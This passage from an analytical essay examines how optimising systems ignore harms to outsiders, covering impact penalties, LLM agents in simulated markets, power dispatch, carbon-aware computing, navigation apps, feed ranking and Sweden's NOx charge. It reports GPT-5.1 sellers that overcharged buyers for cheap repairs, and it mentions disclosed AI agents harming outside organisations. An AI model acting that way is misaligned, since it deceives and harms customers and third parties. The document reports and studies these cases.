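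The method's mathematical guarantee is weak over short periods. Let λ* be the weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. If the weight starts at zero, the average loss after T actions can exceed the target by at most (λ*/η + 1)/T. If λ* were 1, this would allow an excess of 11 percentage points after 100 actions, so the guaranteed rate for a 10% target would be 21%, about the same as with no penalty. After 10,000 actions, the excess would be at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

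The guarantee also requires a baseline action that does no harm, overseers who can distinguish it from other actions, and an accurate report of each loss. In the MACHIAVELLI test, the reports came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that was playing. The method can handle late reports, as long as the delay has a limit. It doesn't help with a loss that nobody sees, and Overman and Bayati say that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. A system could stay within a tolerated rate of 5% and still drain the marsh with a single action.

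### A planner that learns taxes

A robot alone in a grid harms nobody but its designer. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, study several agents that affect one another, and add a planner that learns to tax them. Each agent tries to maximise its own reward. At every step the planner takes a share θᵢ of agent i's reward rᵢ, puts the money into a pool, and returns a share δᵢ of the pool, so the agent ends up with

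rᵢ − θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σⱼ θⱼrⱼ.

The planner can set different rates for each agent and adjust them as the situation changes. It also has an incentive to balance taxes and payments.

In the smallest version of a test game called Escape Room, one player can open the door and earn 10 points only if another player pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Ordinary selfish agents fail because each would rather wait for another to pull the lever. If a planner takes 30% of the prize and gives it to the player at the lever, that player comes out 2 points ahead and the other keeps 7. Hua and colleagues' agents learned to escape in a single step, which gives the highest possible total.

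The other test, Cleanup, more closely resembles pollution. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but waste builds up in the water supply and stops apples from growing, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it up. With two agents on a small map, several methods without a tax planner also came close to the best result, so the tax added little. Hua and colleagues report that the planner improved on the methods they compared it with in a harder test, which had five agents on a larger map with slower-growing apples. In the run they describe in detail, two agents only picked apples and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned full-time and relied on the payments for its income, and two did some of each.

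The planner has information that no regulator of a real river has. It sees the whole state of the game and every agent's actions, so it never has to work out who left the waste. Its own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, so it knows the total welfare after every step. Apples are worth the same to everyone, so the planner can add them up without surveys or damage models. It can also replay the game many times under different taxes, which a regulator can't do with a real town.

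The planner's welfare measure also counts only the agents in the game. If the waste harmed people downstream who weren't counted, taxing for that harm wouldn't raise measured welfare, and the planner might even pay the cleaner to wash the waste down to them. The experiment shows that a program can find useful tax rates by trial and error once somebody has measured the welfare of everyone affected.

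Hua and colleagues' definition of an externality is less convincing than their results. They define it as the total welfare lost when one agent departs from the best joint plan, which subtracts the agent's own gain from the harm to others. Suppose two players earn 3 points each by cooperating, and a player who cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. The harm to the other player is 3 points, but total welfare falls by only 1. A tax of 3 would leave the cheater with 2 points, less than cooperating earns, but a tax of 1 would leave 4, so the player would still gain by cheating. The printed formula also adds the tax to the agent's reward instead of subtracting it. These problems don't undermine the experiments, because the planner learns its tax rates from the games and doesn't calculate them from the formula.

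### Companies run by language models

The agents in Escape Room and Cleanup start with no knowledge of the world. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about business, pollution and fairness, so they might take account of other people without a penalty or a tax. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight language models each run a company in the same simulated market for 500 days. The models set prices, ordered stock, bought advertising and invested in research. Each company's score was its final cash and stock, minus what it started with.

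To find out how a model affected the others, Yan and colleagues replaced it with a simple fixed policy, kept the other seven in place, and reran the market. The table gives the average difference each model made, in thousands of dollars, over three versions of the market.

| Model | Own score | Rivals' scores | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
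| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained slightly more for itself than GPT-6 Astra did, but Sol's rivals lost a combined $221,000, while Astra's rivals did $350,000 better. Judged only by their own scores, the two models would have rated about equally. The companies as a group still lost money with Astra in the market, so its positive total means that they lost less.

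Yan and colleagues call these effects externalities, but they resemble losses transmitted through prices much more than damage from smoke. Each day, the simulation assigns customers to one of the eight companies or to no purchase, based on how attractive each offer is. No company can damage another's stock or use up its supplies. A rival loses because customers go elsewhere, and those customers presumably prefer what they get. The scores leave out the customers' gain, so Sol's overall effect on society could be positive.

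It could also be negative. Losses through prices cancel out only under strong assumptions. One is that companies take prices as given, but these companies set their own. If they spend heavily on advertising just to take customers from each other, that money is a real cost. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that Sol took more orders from its rivals, and that rivals facing Astra saved more by cutting their spending than they lost in sales.

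The results also varied between runs. Sol's effect on the whole market was negative in two of the three versions and positive in the third. Of the 56 effects of one model on another, only four were larger than the usual variation between runs. The study is stronger evidence that a company's own profit is a poor guide to its effect on others than that any particular model helps or harms others.

### Role descriptions and visible payoffs

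A language model might respond to a tax on pollution, or only to the word "pollution". In *When Personas Override Payoffs*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested four small open models in a four-player game. An industrialist chooses whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy green products. In some runs each player got a description of its role, and in others only a number. Some runs showed the payoffs for every combination of choices, and others only described the situation.

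The game had 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, such as a carbon tax of $200 a tonne, it was an equilibrium for everyone to choose the green option, meaning that no player could gain by switching alone. In the other 12, such as a debt crisis, the equilibrium was for everyone to choose the dirty or passive option. An industrialist in the debt crisis earned between 9.5 and 15 points by polluting and at most 3 by staying clean.

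The next table shows how often the players reached an equilibrium in the 41 green scenarios.

| Model | Role, payoffs hidden | Role, payoffs shown | No role, payoffs hidden | No role, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |

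The models seem to have leaned towards the green option whether or not it was profitable. When pollution was the profitable choice, they almost never reached the equilibrium. With role descriptions, the rate in those 12 scenarios was between 0% and 6.7%. The first column therefore doesn't show that a high carbon tax works on language models. Manoranjan and Gaikwad report no separate result for the carbon tax scenario.

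Only the two Qwen models followed the payoffs when polluting was more profitable, and only when they were shown the numbers and assigned no role. Under those conditions, Qwen-32B reached the dirty equilibrium in 90% of runs and Qwen-7B in 65%, but Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in only 17% of the green scenarios. A Pigouvian tax relies on whoever pays it being able to work out which choice is now cheapest, and Qwen-32B did this badly in the green scenarios even though it responded most strongly to payoffs in the dirty ones.

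The role descriptions may not account for the whole difference, because players without a role also received instructions to reason about best responses and equilibria. The wording did matter. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions of the role descriptions with the same payoffs, a typical scenario produced more than two different outcomes. The models have at most 32 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so current models might calculate better. They might also respond more or less strongly to the labels on the industrialist's options, "POLLUTE" and "CLEAN", which suggest how people would judge each choice.

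### Adding the other party to the objective

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (March 2026), Erlei and Meub had copies of GPT-5.1 play a seller and a buyer, neutrally named "Player A" and "Player B", in a market that works like a garage. Only the seller knows whether the buyer's problem is big or small. A cheap repair costs the seller $2 and fixes only small problems, while a thorough repair costs $6 and fixes both kinds. A working repair is worth $10 to the buyer, who has to pay even if the problem remains.

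Erlei and Meub varied one sentence in the sellers' instructions. Some sellers were told to maximise only their own payoff, some to consider only fairness between themselves and the buyer, and some to maximise the two players' total payoff. Others were given no objective. In single encounters without legal rules, sellers with the selfish objective or no objective always planned to do the cheap repair and charge the higher price. The fairness and total-payoff objectives removed nearly all the cheating, apart from some unnecessary thorough repairs by sellers with the fairness objective.

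In longer games of 16 rounds, four sellers and four buyers could together earn at most $384.

| Seller's objective | Total income when buyers can't recognise sellers | Total income when they can |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | $234 | $322 |
| Own payoff | $244 | $155 |
| Fairness | $340–350 | $340–350 |
| Total payoff | $340–350 | $340–350 |

Letting buyers recognise sellers helped when the sellers had no stated objective but made things much worse when the sellers were selfish, because buyers kept returning to sellers who cost them money. Reputation is supposed to discourage cheating, since a cheated buyer can go elsewhere. The sentence about the buyer had a larger and more reliable effect than reputation.

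The sellers who maximised the total payoff lost $60 over the 16 rounds, while their buyers gained $405. A price moves money from buyer to seller and leaves the total unchanged, so this objective gave the sellers no reason to cover their costs. In a real market they would soon have gone out of business. Sellers who aimed at fairness created nearly the same total without losing as much.

This is good evidence that a model can protect somebody's interests when its objective mentions them. It also suggests that a capable model may give those interests no weight when its instructions don't mention them. However, the instructions also told the sellers to find a strategy and reminded them that they had no legal duty to fix the problem. The buyers take part in the trade, can refuse it, and have payoffs stated in dollars, so they aren't outsiders. A seller that maximises the total payoff of Players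 A and B would still pour its used oil into the river if that saved a dollar, because the total leaves out harm to anyone else.

### Pollution that the instructions leave out

None of these experiments with language models puts an agent in charge of something that pollutes while leaving the pollution out of its instructions. CEO Arena has no pollution, and in the policy game it appears in the list of choices. In a 2024 simulation, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had language models run factories beside a shared river, but the instructions explained how production polluted the water. The factory owners also needed clean water, so they bore part of the harm.

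In a more direct test, a model would run a simulated factory for profit using the plant's ordinary records. Researchers could vary whether the records include a column for emissions, whether the instructions mention it, and whether the factory pays a charge for emissions. If the model cut emissions without an instruction or charge, that would suggest it had learned from human writing to limit pollution, as the small models in the policy game may have done. If it ignored the column, it would resemble the sellers with no stated objective. The policy game and the market study suggest opposite results, but they used different models and wording, so it is hard to guess which result this test would produce.

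Such a test would still cover only harms that its designers had thought of, because they must write a harm into the simulation before they can score it. A simulated Indian farm built in 1993 would not have included diclofenac's harm to the vultures, so an agent could have given the drug to every animal and received a perfect score for avoiding harm.

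## Observation: optimising systems in use

Optimising programs already decide which power stations run, when data centres do their computing, which roads drivers take and which posts people read. All four kinds of program affect people who have no say in them.

### Power dispatch

The operator of an electricity grid uses a program to decide how much each power station should produce. In its simplest form, the program minimises

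Σᵢ cᵢPᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the output of station i and cᵢ is its bid, the price it asks per megawatt-hour (MWh). The outputs must add up to demand, no station can exceed its capacity, and no power line can carry more than its limit. Smoke affects the result only if it raises somebody's bid.

Suppose a coal plant and a gas plant, each with a capacity of 500 megawatts (MW), have to supply 600 MW between them. For each MWh, the coal plant bids $25 and emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide, while the gas plant bids $35 and emits 0.4 tonnes. The program runs the coal plant at full capacity and takes the last 100 MW from gas. If the plants have to pay p dollars per tonne, the bids become 25 + p and 35 + 0.4p. These are equal when 0.6p = 10, so the program runs the gas plant first once the carbon price exceeds about $16.70 per tonne.

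| Carbon price | Coal | Gas | Hourly cost before carbon payments | Hourly emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $16.70 | 500 MW | 100 MW | $16,000 | 540 tonnes |
| Above $16.70 | 100 MW | 500 MW | $20,000 | 300 tonnes |

Nobody has to rewrite the program, because the carbon price reaches it through the bids. In this example, the price doesn't have to be accurate either, because with demand fixed, $20 and $190 a tonne lead to the same dispatch. Accuracy matters more on a real grid, where the order of the many plants changes at many different prices and the price also affects which plants companies build.

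Other pollutants can also change the order. *Dynamic Smart Charging Through Integrated Agent-based Simulation and Optimization Modeling* (2026), a study of electric-car charging in Texas, values the damage from a tonne of sulphur dioxide at $16,600. A coal plant that emits one kilogram per MWh does $16.60 of damage per MWh, more than the $10 gap between the bids. Charging for that damage would put gas first even without a carbon price.

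The harm from sulphur depends on who lives downwind, so a dispatch program needs a damage estimate for each plant. Kerl, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *New approach for optimal electricity planning and dispatching*, added such estimates to a model of power stations in Georgia. They used a simplified air-quality model to predict, hour by hour, how each plant's emissions would affect the air people breathed. Running some existing plants more and others less at selected hours between 2004 and 2011 could have saved about $176 million in health costs while adding about $84 million in generating costs.

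Bin Thaneya and Horvath (2023), in *Exploring Regional Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Exposure Reduction Pathways*, did the same for Illinois and included transmission limits. They estimated how much pollution people would inhale per MWh from each plant, and charged about $80 million per kilogram inhaled. Adding this charge to the objective cut health damage by about 70%, or at least $1.2 billion a year, and raised operating costs by 6%, or $270 million. Such a large reduction in damage was possible because plants that met only a quarter of demand caused about 80% of the exposure.

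The Illinois result is based on an approximate network and one average day per month. The model's predictions followed actual output closely overall, but its average fractional error across plants was 65% to 84%, so it is probably unreliable for small plants. Still, the benefit is more than four times the cost, which leaves considerable room for error.

*Towards a Health-Based Power Grid Optimization in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) proposes a program that minimises hospital admissions from air pollution, subject to a limit on average emissions. Because the program counts admissions, it doesn't have to state a price for illness, though any limit on extra fuel spending would imply one.

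Least-cost dispatch can also reduce pollution, even when pollution is not part of its objective. China has traditionally divided generation roughly equally among its power plants. In simulations reported in *The Health and Climate Benefits of Economic Dispatch in China's Power System*, switching to least-cost dispatch raised coal generation by 7.5% but cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3%, because efficient coal plants supplied more of the power. These plants burn less fuel per MWh, which also makes them cheaper to run.

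### Computing schedules

A data centre can delay some of its work for several hours or send it to another data centre. Google, for example, plans a day ahead how much flexible work each of its data centres will accept in each hour. To reduce emissions, the scheduler needs a figure for how clean the electricity is at each time and place.

The usual figure is average carbon intensity, a grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. Marginal carbon intensity is the change in emissions per unit of extra demand. The coal and gas plants show how much the two can differ. Suppose one grid has no carbon price and runs coal first, while an otherwise identical grid has a carbon price of $20 a tonne and runs gas first.

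| Grid | Average (tonnes per MWh) | Marginal (tonnes per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon price | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| $20 carbon price | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A company that uses each grid's average emissions rate would move 10 MWh of computing from the first grid to the second, and its reported emissions would fall from 9 tonnes to 5. But the first grid would burn less gas, saving 4 tonnes, and the second would burn more coal, adding 10. Total emissions would rise by 6 tonnes.

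Jiang, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?*, found a similar problem in a small model where customers count each tonne of average emissions as a $20 cost. Customers cut their demand more when each MWh cut did less to reduce emissions. When the cheap plants were dirty, they cut demand by a third, and each MWh cut avoided about half a tonne of emissions. When the cheap plants were clean, they cut demand by less than 3%, although each MWh cut avoided a full tonne.

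Such conflicts are common in real data. *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals* (Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) compared the two figures in 65 regions and found that they tended to move in opposite directions in 36 of the regions. When a scheduler delayed jobs to minimise one figure, emissions measured by the other rose. Ontario, for instance, has a low average because it relies on nuclear and hydroelectric power, but a large increase in demand may make it burn more gas. California has a higher average, but extra demand there can use solar power that would otherwise be wasted.

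A scheduler needs the marginal figure to estimate the effect of moving a job, for the same reason that a Pigouvian tax uses marginal damage. *CATS* (2026), which simulates schedules for AI data centres, uses the marginal figure for this reason. The car-charging study from Texas mixes marginal and average figures, multiplying a marginal damage per tonne by an average number of tonnes per MWh.

But no meter records marginal emissions, because they depend on what the grid would have done without the extra demand. Designers of impact penalties face the same difficulty when they choose a baseline. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) judged the marginal figure too uncertain to use and noted that Google's scheduler also relied on the average. Electricity Maps, a leading supplier of carbon data, stopped selling marginal figures in 2024 after almost a decade of work on them, as its *From power markets to reality*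 explains.

*Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) suggests using excess power instead, which is electricity that plants could supply but the grid cannot use. California already publishes how much it wastes each hour, and a scheduler can also use this figure to determine how much work it can add before another plant has to start. However, excess power doesn't help a scheduler choose between an hour when coal plants would meet extra demand and an hour when gas plants would.

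The most detailed test so far is a simulation in *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers* (Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026). It used a close replica of the 2023 Texas electricity market, with nearly 8,900 connection points. The simulation placed a 400 MW data centre at each of two sites and let it move about 7.5% of its daily electricity use to other hours. The table shows how much this reduced emissions from the whole grid, in thousands of tonnes a year.

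| What the scheduler follows | Windy northern site | Eastern site with coal and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Average carbon intensity | 10.9 | −8.8 |
| WattTime's marginal estimate | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| Local wind and solar output | 17.8 | −4.3 |
| Local electricity price | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| A different signal on different days | 42.9 | 18.9 |
| Best possible schedule | 65.4 | 36.4 |

In the east, scheduling by the average increased emissions. Most of the paper's researchers work at Google, which has used the average in its own scheduling, so they had little reason to look for this result. The rule that switches between signals follows the local price on days when the lowest price is close to zero, which at the windy site usually means wind power is being wasted. On other days it may use another signal or, in the east, shift nothing. The last row can't be achieved in practice because it requires the grid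 operator's confidential data.

The best schedule would save only 5.8% of the northern site's carbon footprint and 3.2% of the eastern site's. *OpenDC-STEAM* (Niewenhuis, Talluri and colleagues, 2026) simulated three real workloads in 158 regions and found that delaying jobs cut emissions from electricity by 0.7% to 2.9% on average. Earlier work had reported cuts of up to 40%. Much of it assumed perfect knowledge of the best time to run each job, and it ignored the electricity that idle machines use while jobs wait. It also treated each job separately. If five jobs wait for the same low-carbon hour and the data centre has three machines, two jobs have to wait longer and may end up running in a high-carbon one.

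Niewenhuis and colleagues also tested batteries that store clean power for later. In about a third of the regions, making the batteries caused more emissions than using them saved. A scheduler that counted only emissions from electricity would still have recommended them. Running fewer machines cut emissions by 12% to 35%, although the saving at one data centre fell from 12% to 5% once the simulation included equipment failures.

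These savings are all simulated. Field trials show that data centres can shift their load, but not how this affects emissions. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) cites trials at Oracle in which data centres cut their load by 25%. Researchers still have to model the effect on the grid, because they cannot observe the same afternoon without the cut.

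Companies also have a financial reason to shift work. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, following the local price lowered the northern site's electricity bill by 13%, whereas following the true marginal emissions raised it by 6%. Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025) found in *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* that flexible data centres lowered the cost of electricity in every scenario they modelled. But where renewable power was scarce, shifting work to off-peak hours could favour plants that run around the clock and so raise emissions. MIT Sloan reports that more than 20% of consumption, and sometimes about half, would have to move.

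A carbon price on power plants would settle much of the argument over signals. Whichever plant responds to extra demand would include the cost of its emissions in its bid, so data centres could simply look for cheap power. In the two-grid example, one more MWh costs $35 on the first grid and $45 on the second, so a company that wanted to save money would leave its computing where it was. This works because emissions are much easier to measure at a chimney than to trace to a customer.

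However, a carbon price wouldn't cover harm to health. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) estimates that training the same AI model can do ten times as much damage to public health in one place as in another.

### Route guidance

Pigou used the choice between two roads to explain congestion. In the modern version of his example, one road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and every trip takes an hour.

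If a share x takes the second road, the average time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when x = ½, where half the drivers take 30 minutes and the others take an hour. At this split, each extra driver on the second road delays the others on it by a total of half an hour. The right toll is therefore the value of half an hour to a driver, or $10 if time is worth $20 an hour.

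With this toll, a driver on the second road spends 30 minutes and $10, which is as bad as spending an hour. For 1,000 drivers, the toll raises $5,000, which equals the value of the 250 hours they save. Nobody is better off than before until the city spends the money or gives it back, so congestion charges can be unpopular even when they work perfectly.

In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, selfish routing is never more than a third slower on average than the best routing. Pigou's example reaches that limit. The gap can be much larger on roads that slow down abruptly. If the second road takes x⁴ hours instead of x, selfish drivers still average an hour, but the best split averages about 28 minutes.

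A navigation app that gives each driver the fastest route would send all of them down the second road. The app probably already has data on how that road slows as it fills, so better data wouldn't solve the problem. It could instead send half its users down the slow road, rotating which half, for an average trip of 45 minutes. But each driver told to take the slow road could save almost half an hour by ignoring the advice or using a rival app.

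Routing apps can also harm people who aren't driving. In 2016 Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen simulated the roads of Los Angeles with more and more drivers using the apps. Average travel times and total miles fell, but traffic increased in the towns beside the motorways, as drivers used local streets to get round jams. This contrasts with the warning in *POTs* that heavy use of the apps can slow down every driver. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much spare room the side streets have. In either case, travel times don't measure the noise and danger to residents.

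*POTs* gives a formula for this kind of omission. Suppose a well-meaning provider chooses the settings θ* that are best according to its own estimate of social benefit, when it would have chosen θ° if it had known the true benefit B. The externality is

ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°),

which is negative when the choice does harm. For one class of benefit functions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the provider's estimate, as it did with an inaccurate tax on the factory.

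Since many providers are not so well-meaning, the paper proposes "protective optimization technologies", which people outside a system can use without the provider's help. Its two case studies concern credit scoring and traffic from navigation apps. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes by motorway and 17 minutes through a village. If the village adds speed bumps that slow drivers by four minutes, the app will send them back to the motorway. The village doesn't need access to the app's code because it changes the travel times that the app responds to.

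The defence has drawbacks. Residents lose four minutes whenever they drive through, and the traffic may move to the next village, which is why *POTs* describes some of these tools as shifting harm rather than removing it. The law can also limit such defences. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour to keep out drivers avoiding traffic near the George Washington Bridge. A judge struck down the rules that August.

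A route planner that accounts for pollution doesn't necessarily help people other than the traveller. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) combines a street map of New York with a model of fine particles and finds routes that cut a traveller's exposure by about 38% but typically take about 28% longer. The program minimises the traveller's exposure, not the car's emissions. A driver who takes the longer route for cleaner air may well bring more exhaust to the people who live along it.

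### Content ranking

Social media companies rank posts largely by engagement, meaning what users are likely to do with them. Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. For each post, the program predicted the probability of several actions, multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369.

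Suppose 10% of readers would like a holiday photo and 0.5% would reply to it, giving it a score of 0.12. A political insult that 2% would like and 3% would reply to ranks much higher, at 0.42. If 0.1% would also report the insult, its score drops to 0.05. The formula therefore counts harm only to readers who respond to the post. It leaves out, for example, people who never see the insult but have to work with those who did.

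Smitha Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking on 806 users in February 2023. Among the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side. Among the newest posts from accounts the same people followed, the figures were 52% and 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They also didn't prefer these posts to the newest ones, so engagement was a poor proxy even for what readers wanted.

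Researchers who changed people's feeds have found conflicting effects on their attitudes. In the three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the sites, but their political polarisation didn't measurably change. They also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, so removing engagement ranking can make some things worse.

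Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change during the 2024 election campaign. They used a browser extension to move posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, those who saw less of it felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The trial moved only one kind of post, whereas the 2020 experiment replaced the whole ranking and so changed many things at once, and some of their effects may have cancelled out.

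A trial by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, published in 2026, followed nearly 5,000 X users for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. If so, trials that turn an algorithm off would miss some of the effects it has already had.

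The harm can also spread from one user to another. In a six-week experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Those users' own posts then became less toxic, so showing someone a toxic post can harm the people who later read that person's posts. But these users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, so a company that hides such posts on its own initiative can expect to lose money.

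These results are hard to combine into a single measure of harm. Researchers have measured the share of angry posts, degrees of warmth, political opinions and the toxicity of language, and there is no accepted rate for converting one into another. People also disagree about whether some of the effects are harmful. Some voters would welcome a shift towards conservative opinions and others would regret it, whereas everyone would rather breathe less soot.

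Asking people what they would pay can yield a dollar estimate of a platform's overall effect on its users, but not of the marginal damage of one more angry post. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave together. This suggests that a platform can make people worse off even though each of them chooses to use it.

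### Missing measurements and missing incentives

| System | What operators can measure | What is hard to measure | Reason to ignore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power dispatch | Emissions from each large plant | Health damage by location | Cheaper electricity |
| Computing schedules | Electricity use by hour and place | Emissions caused by moving a job | Cheaper electricity or lower reported emissions |
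| Route guidance | Travel times on each road | Noise and danger on local streets | Faster trips for the app's users |
| Content ranking | Clicks, replies and time spent | Effects on attitudes and on non-users | More advertising revenue |

If every operator received a perfect measurement of the harm but didn't have to pay for it, power dispatch would hardly change, because the operator would still have to minimise the bids, and the people who breathe the smoke don't bid. The two-road app wouldn't change either, since it already has the travel times. In both cases the main thing missing is an incentive, and a charge based on existing measurements could correct much of the problem. Noise on local streets is different, because a toll based only on delays to other drivers would leave it out.

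Perfect measurement would help most with computing schedules. Some companies already try to reduce their emissions, and a reliable marginal emissions figure would stop them from moving work to the wrong grid. The figure wouldn't affect companies that care only about their electricity bills. Those companies would need a carbon price to change their schedules, and with one in place, the marginal figure would matter much less.

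In content ranking, a tax on engagement would be easy to collect, but it would apply to holiday photos as well as insults. A more precise tax would require agreement about which effects on people's opinions count as harm, and more accurate measurement can't produce that agreement.

Control can be missing as well, since in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had harmed outside organisations.

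## Field evidence: what happens when a harm is measured and charged for

In 1992 Sweden began charging large power and heating plants for the nitrogen oxides they emit, and required them to install meters so that it could calculate the charge. The plants then had both a measurement of the harm and a reason to reduce it, and most optimising systems in use today lack at least one of these.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

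A government can tax sulphur pollution fairly accurately through the fuel, because nearly all the sulphur in the smoke comes from it. Nitrogen oxides also form from the air in the furnace, in amounts that depend on flame temperature, air supply and how well the gases mix. Two boilers that burn the same fuel can therefore emit different amounts, and only a meter in the chimney will show the difference.

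Monitoring emissions was expensive, costing each plant 140,000 to 193,000 kronor a year according to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010) in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*. The charge was 40 kronor per kilogram of NOx. In 1992 the plants in the scheme emitted an average of 407 kilograms per gigawatt-hour (GWh) of useful energy. The table applies that average to plants of three sizes.

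| Yearly output | Emissions | Yearly charge | Value of a 40% cut, at 40 kronor per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GWh | 2,035 kg | 81,400 kronor | 32,560 kronor |
| 25 GWh | 10,175 kg | 407,000 kronor | 162,800 kronor |
| 50 GWh | 20,350 kg | 814,000 kronor | 325,600 kronor |

If a kilogram of nitrogen oxides does 40 kronor of harm, a meter at the smallest plant costs more than all the harm it measures. At a plant producing 25 GWh a year, the reduction in harm is worth roughly as much as the meter costs, not counting what the plant spends to reduce emissions. Sweden first included only plants that produced at least 50 GWh a year. As monitoring became cheaper, it lowered the threshold to 40 GWh in 1996 and 25 GWh in 1997, and the number of plants covered rose from about 200 to about 400.

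Charging only the large plants would have put them at a disadvantage against small ones. The government therefore returns the revenue, less an administration fee of under 1%, in proportion to the energy each plant produces. If two plants each produce 100 GWh, one emitting 30 tonnes and the other 50, the first pays 1.2 million kronor and the second pays 2 million. Each gets back 1.6 million, so the dirtier plant in effect pays the cleaner one 400,000.

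The refund slightly weakens the incentive, because a plant that cuts its emissions also shrinks the pool of money refunded. The plant saves 40 × (1 − s) kronor per kilogram cut, where s is its share of all the energy produced. If there were only two plants with equal output, each would save 20 kronor. In the scheme, no owner ever had more than 12% of the output, so even the largest saved about 35 kronor, and most saved nearly 40.

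The refund has two other drawbacks. The plants as a group don't pay for the pollution that remains, so they produce more energy than they would under an ordinary tax. A plant that finds a cheap way to cut emissions also has a reason to keep it secret, since its refund shrinks if the others copy it.

Between 1992 and 2007, emissions per GWh fell by half, from 407 kilograms to 205. Total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year while energy output rose by 77%, partly because more plants had joined.

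It is harder to say how much of the fall the charge caused. Researchers have no comparison group of similar plants that had meters but paid no charge, and no systematic record of the equipment plants had before 1992. The timing suggests the charge had an effect, because the share of plants reporting some measure to reduce nitrogen oxides rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% a year later. In a survey of 114 plants, managers said they would not have taken 47% of their measures without the charge. They took another 22% mainly to meet legal limits and the rest for other reasons. A later sample of 73 plants emitted on average 40% less than the law allowed, so the limits alone can't explain their low emissions.

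Some industries responded much less than others. Pulp and paper mills emitted 336 kilograms per GWh in 1996, compared with the roughly 250 predicted if plants had minimised their costs. Chemical and food plants emitted more than twice the predicted amount, while energy companies emitted slightly less than predicted. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that boilers are a lower priority for a paper mill than for a company that sells energy.

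Some of the harm moved to pollutants that the scheme doesn't charge for, as in the earlier example of partial pricing. Measures against nitrogen oxides often increase carbon monoxide, nitrous oxide and ammonia. A rough valuation put this extra pollution at 23% of the scheme's total cost. When Sweden lowered the 50 GWh threshold for the charge in 1996, 16 plants with an output of 50 to 70 GWh appeared in the records for the first time. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suspect that several had been holding production just under 50 GWh to avoid the charge. These plants accounted for only 2.5% of the large plants' emissions.

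With all these costs included, it cost 25 to 40 kronor to avoid a kilogram in the first five years. The scheme was therefore worthwhile if a kilogram did at least 40 kronor of harm, which is an untested assumption in the calculation.

### Carbon prices

Carbon dioxide is easier to charge for. Almost all the carbon in a fuel becomes carbon dioxide when the fuel burns, so a government can work out the emissions from fuel records without a meter in every chimney.

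The most recent systematic review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024), combines 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. Emissions fell in at least 17 of these schemes, although most of the prices were low. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

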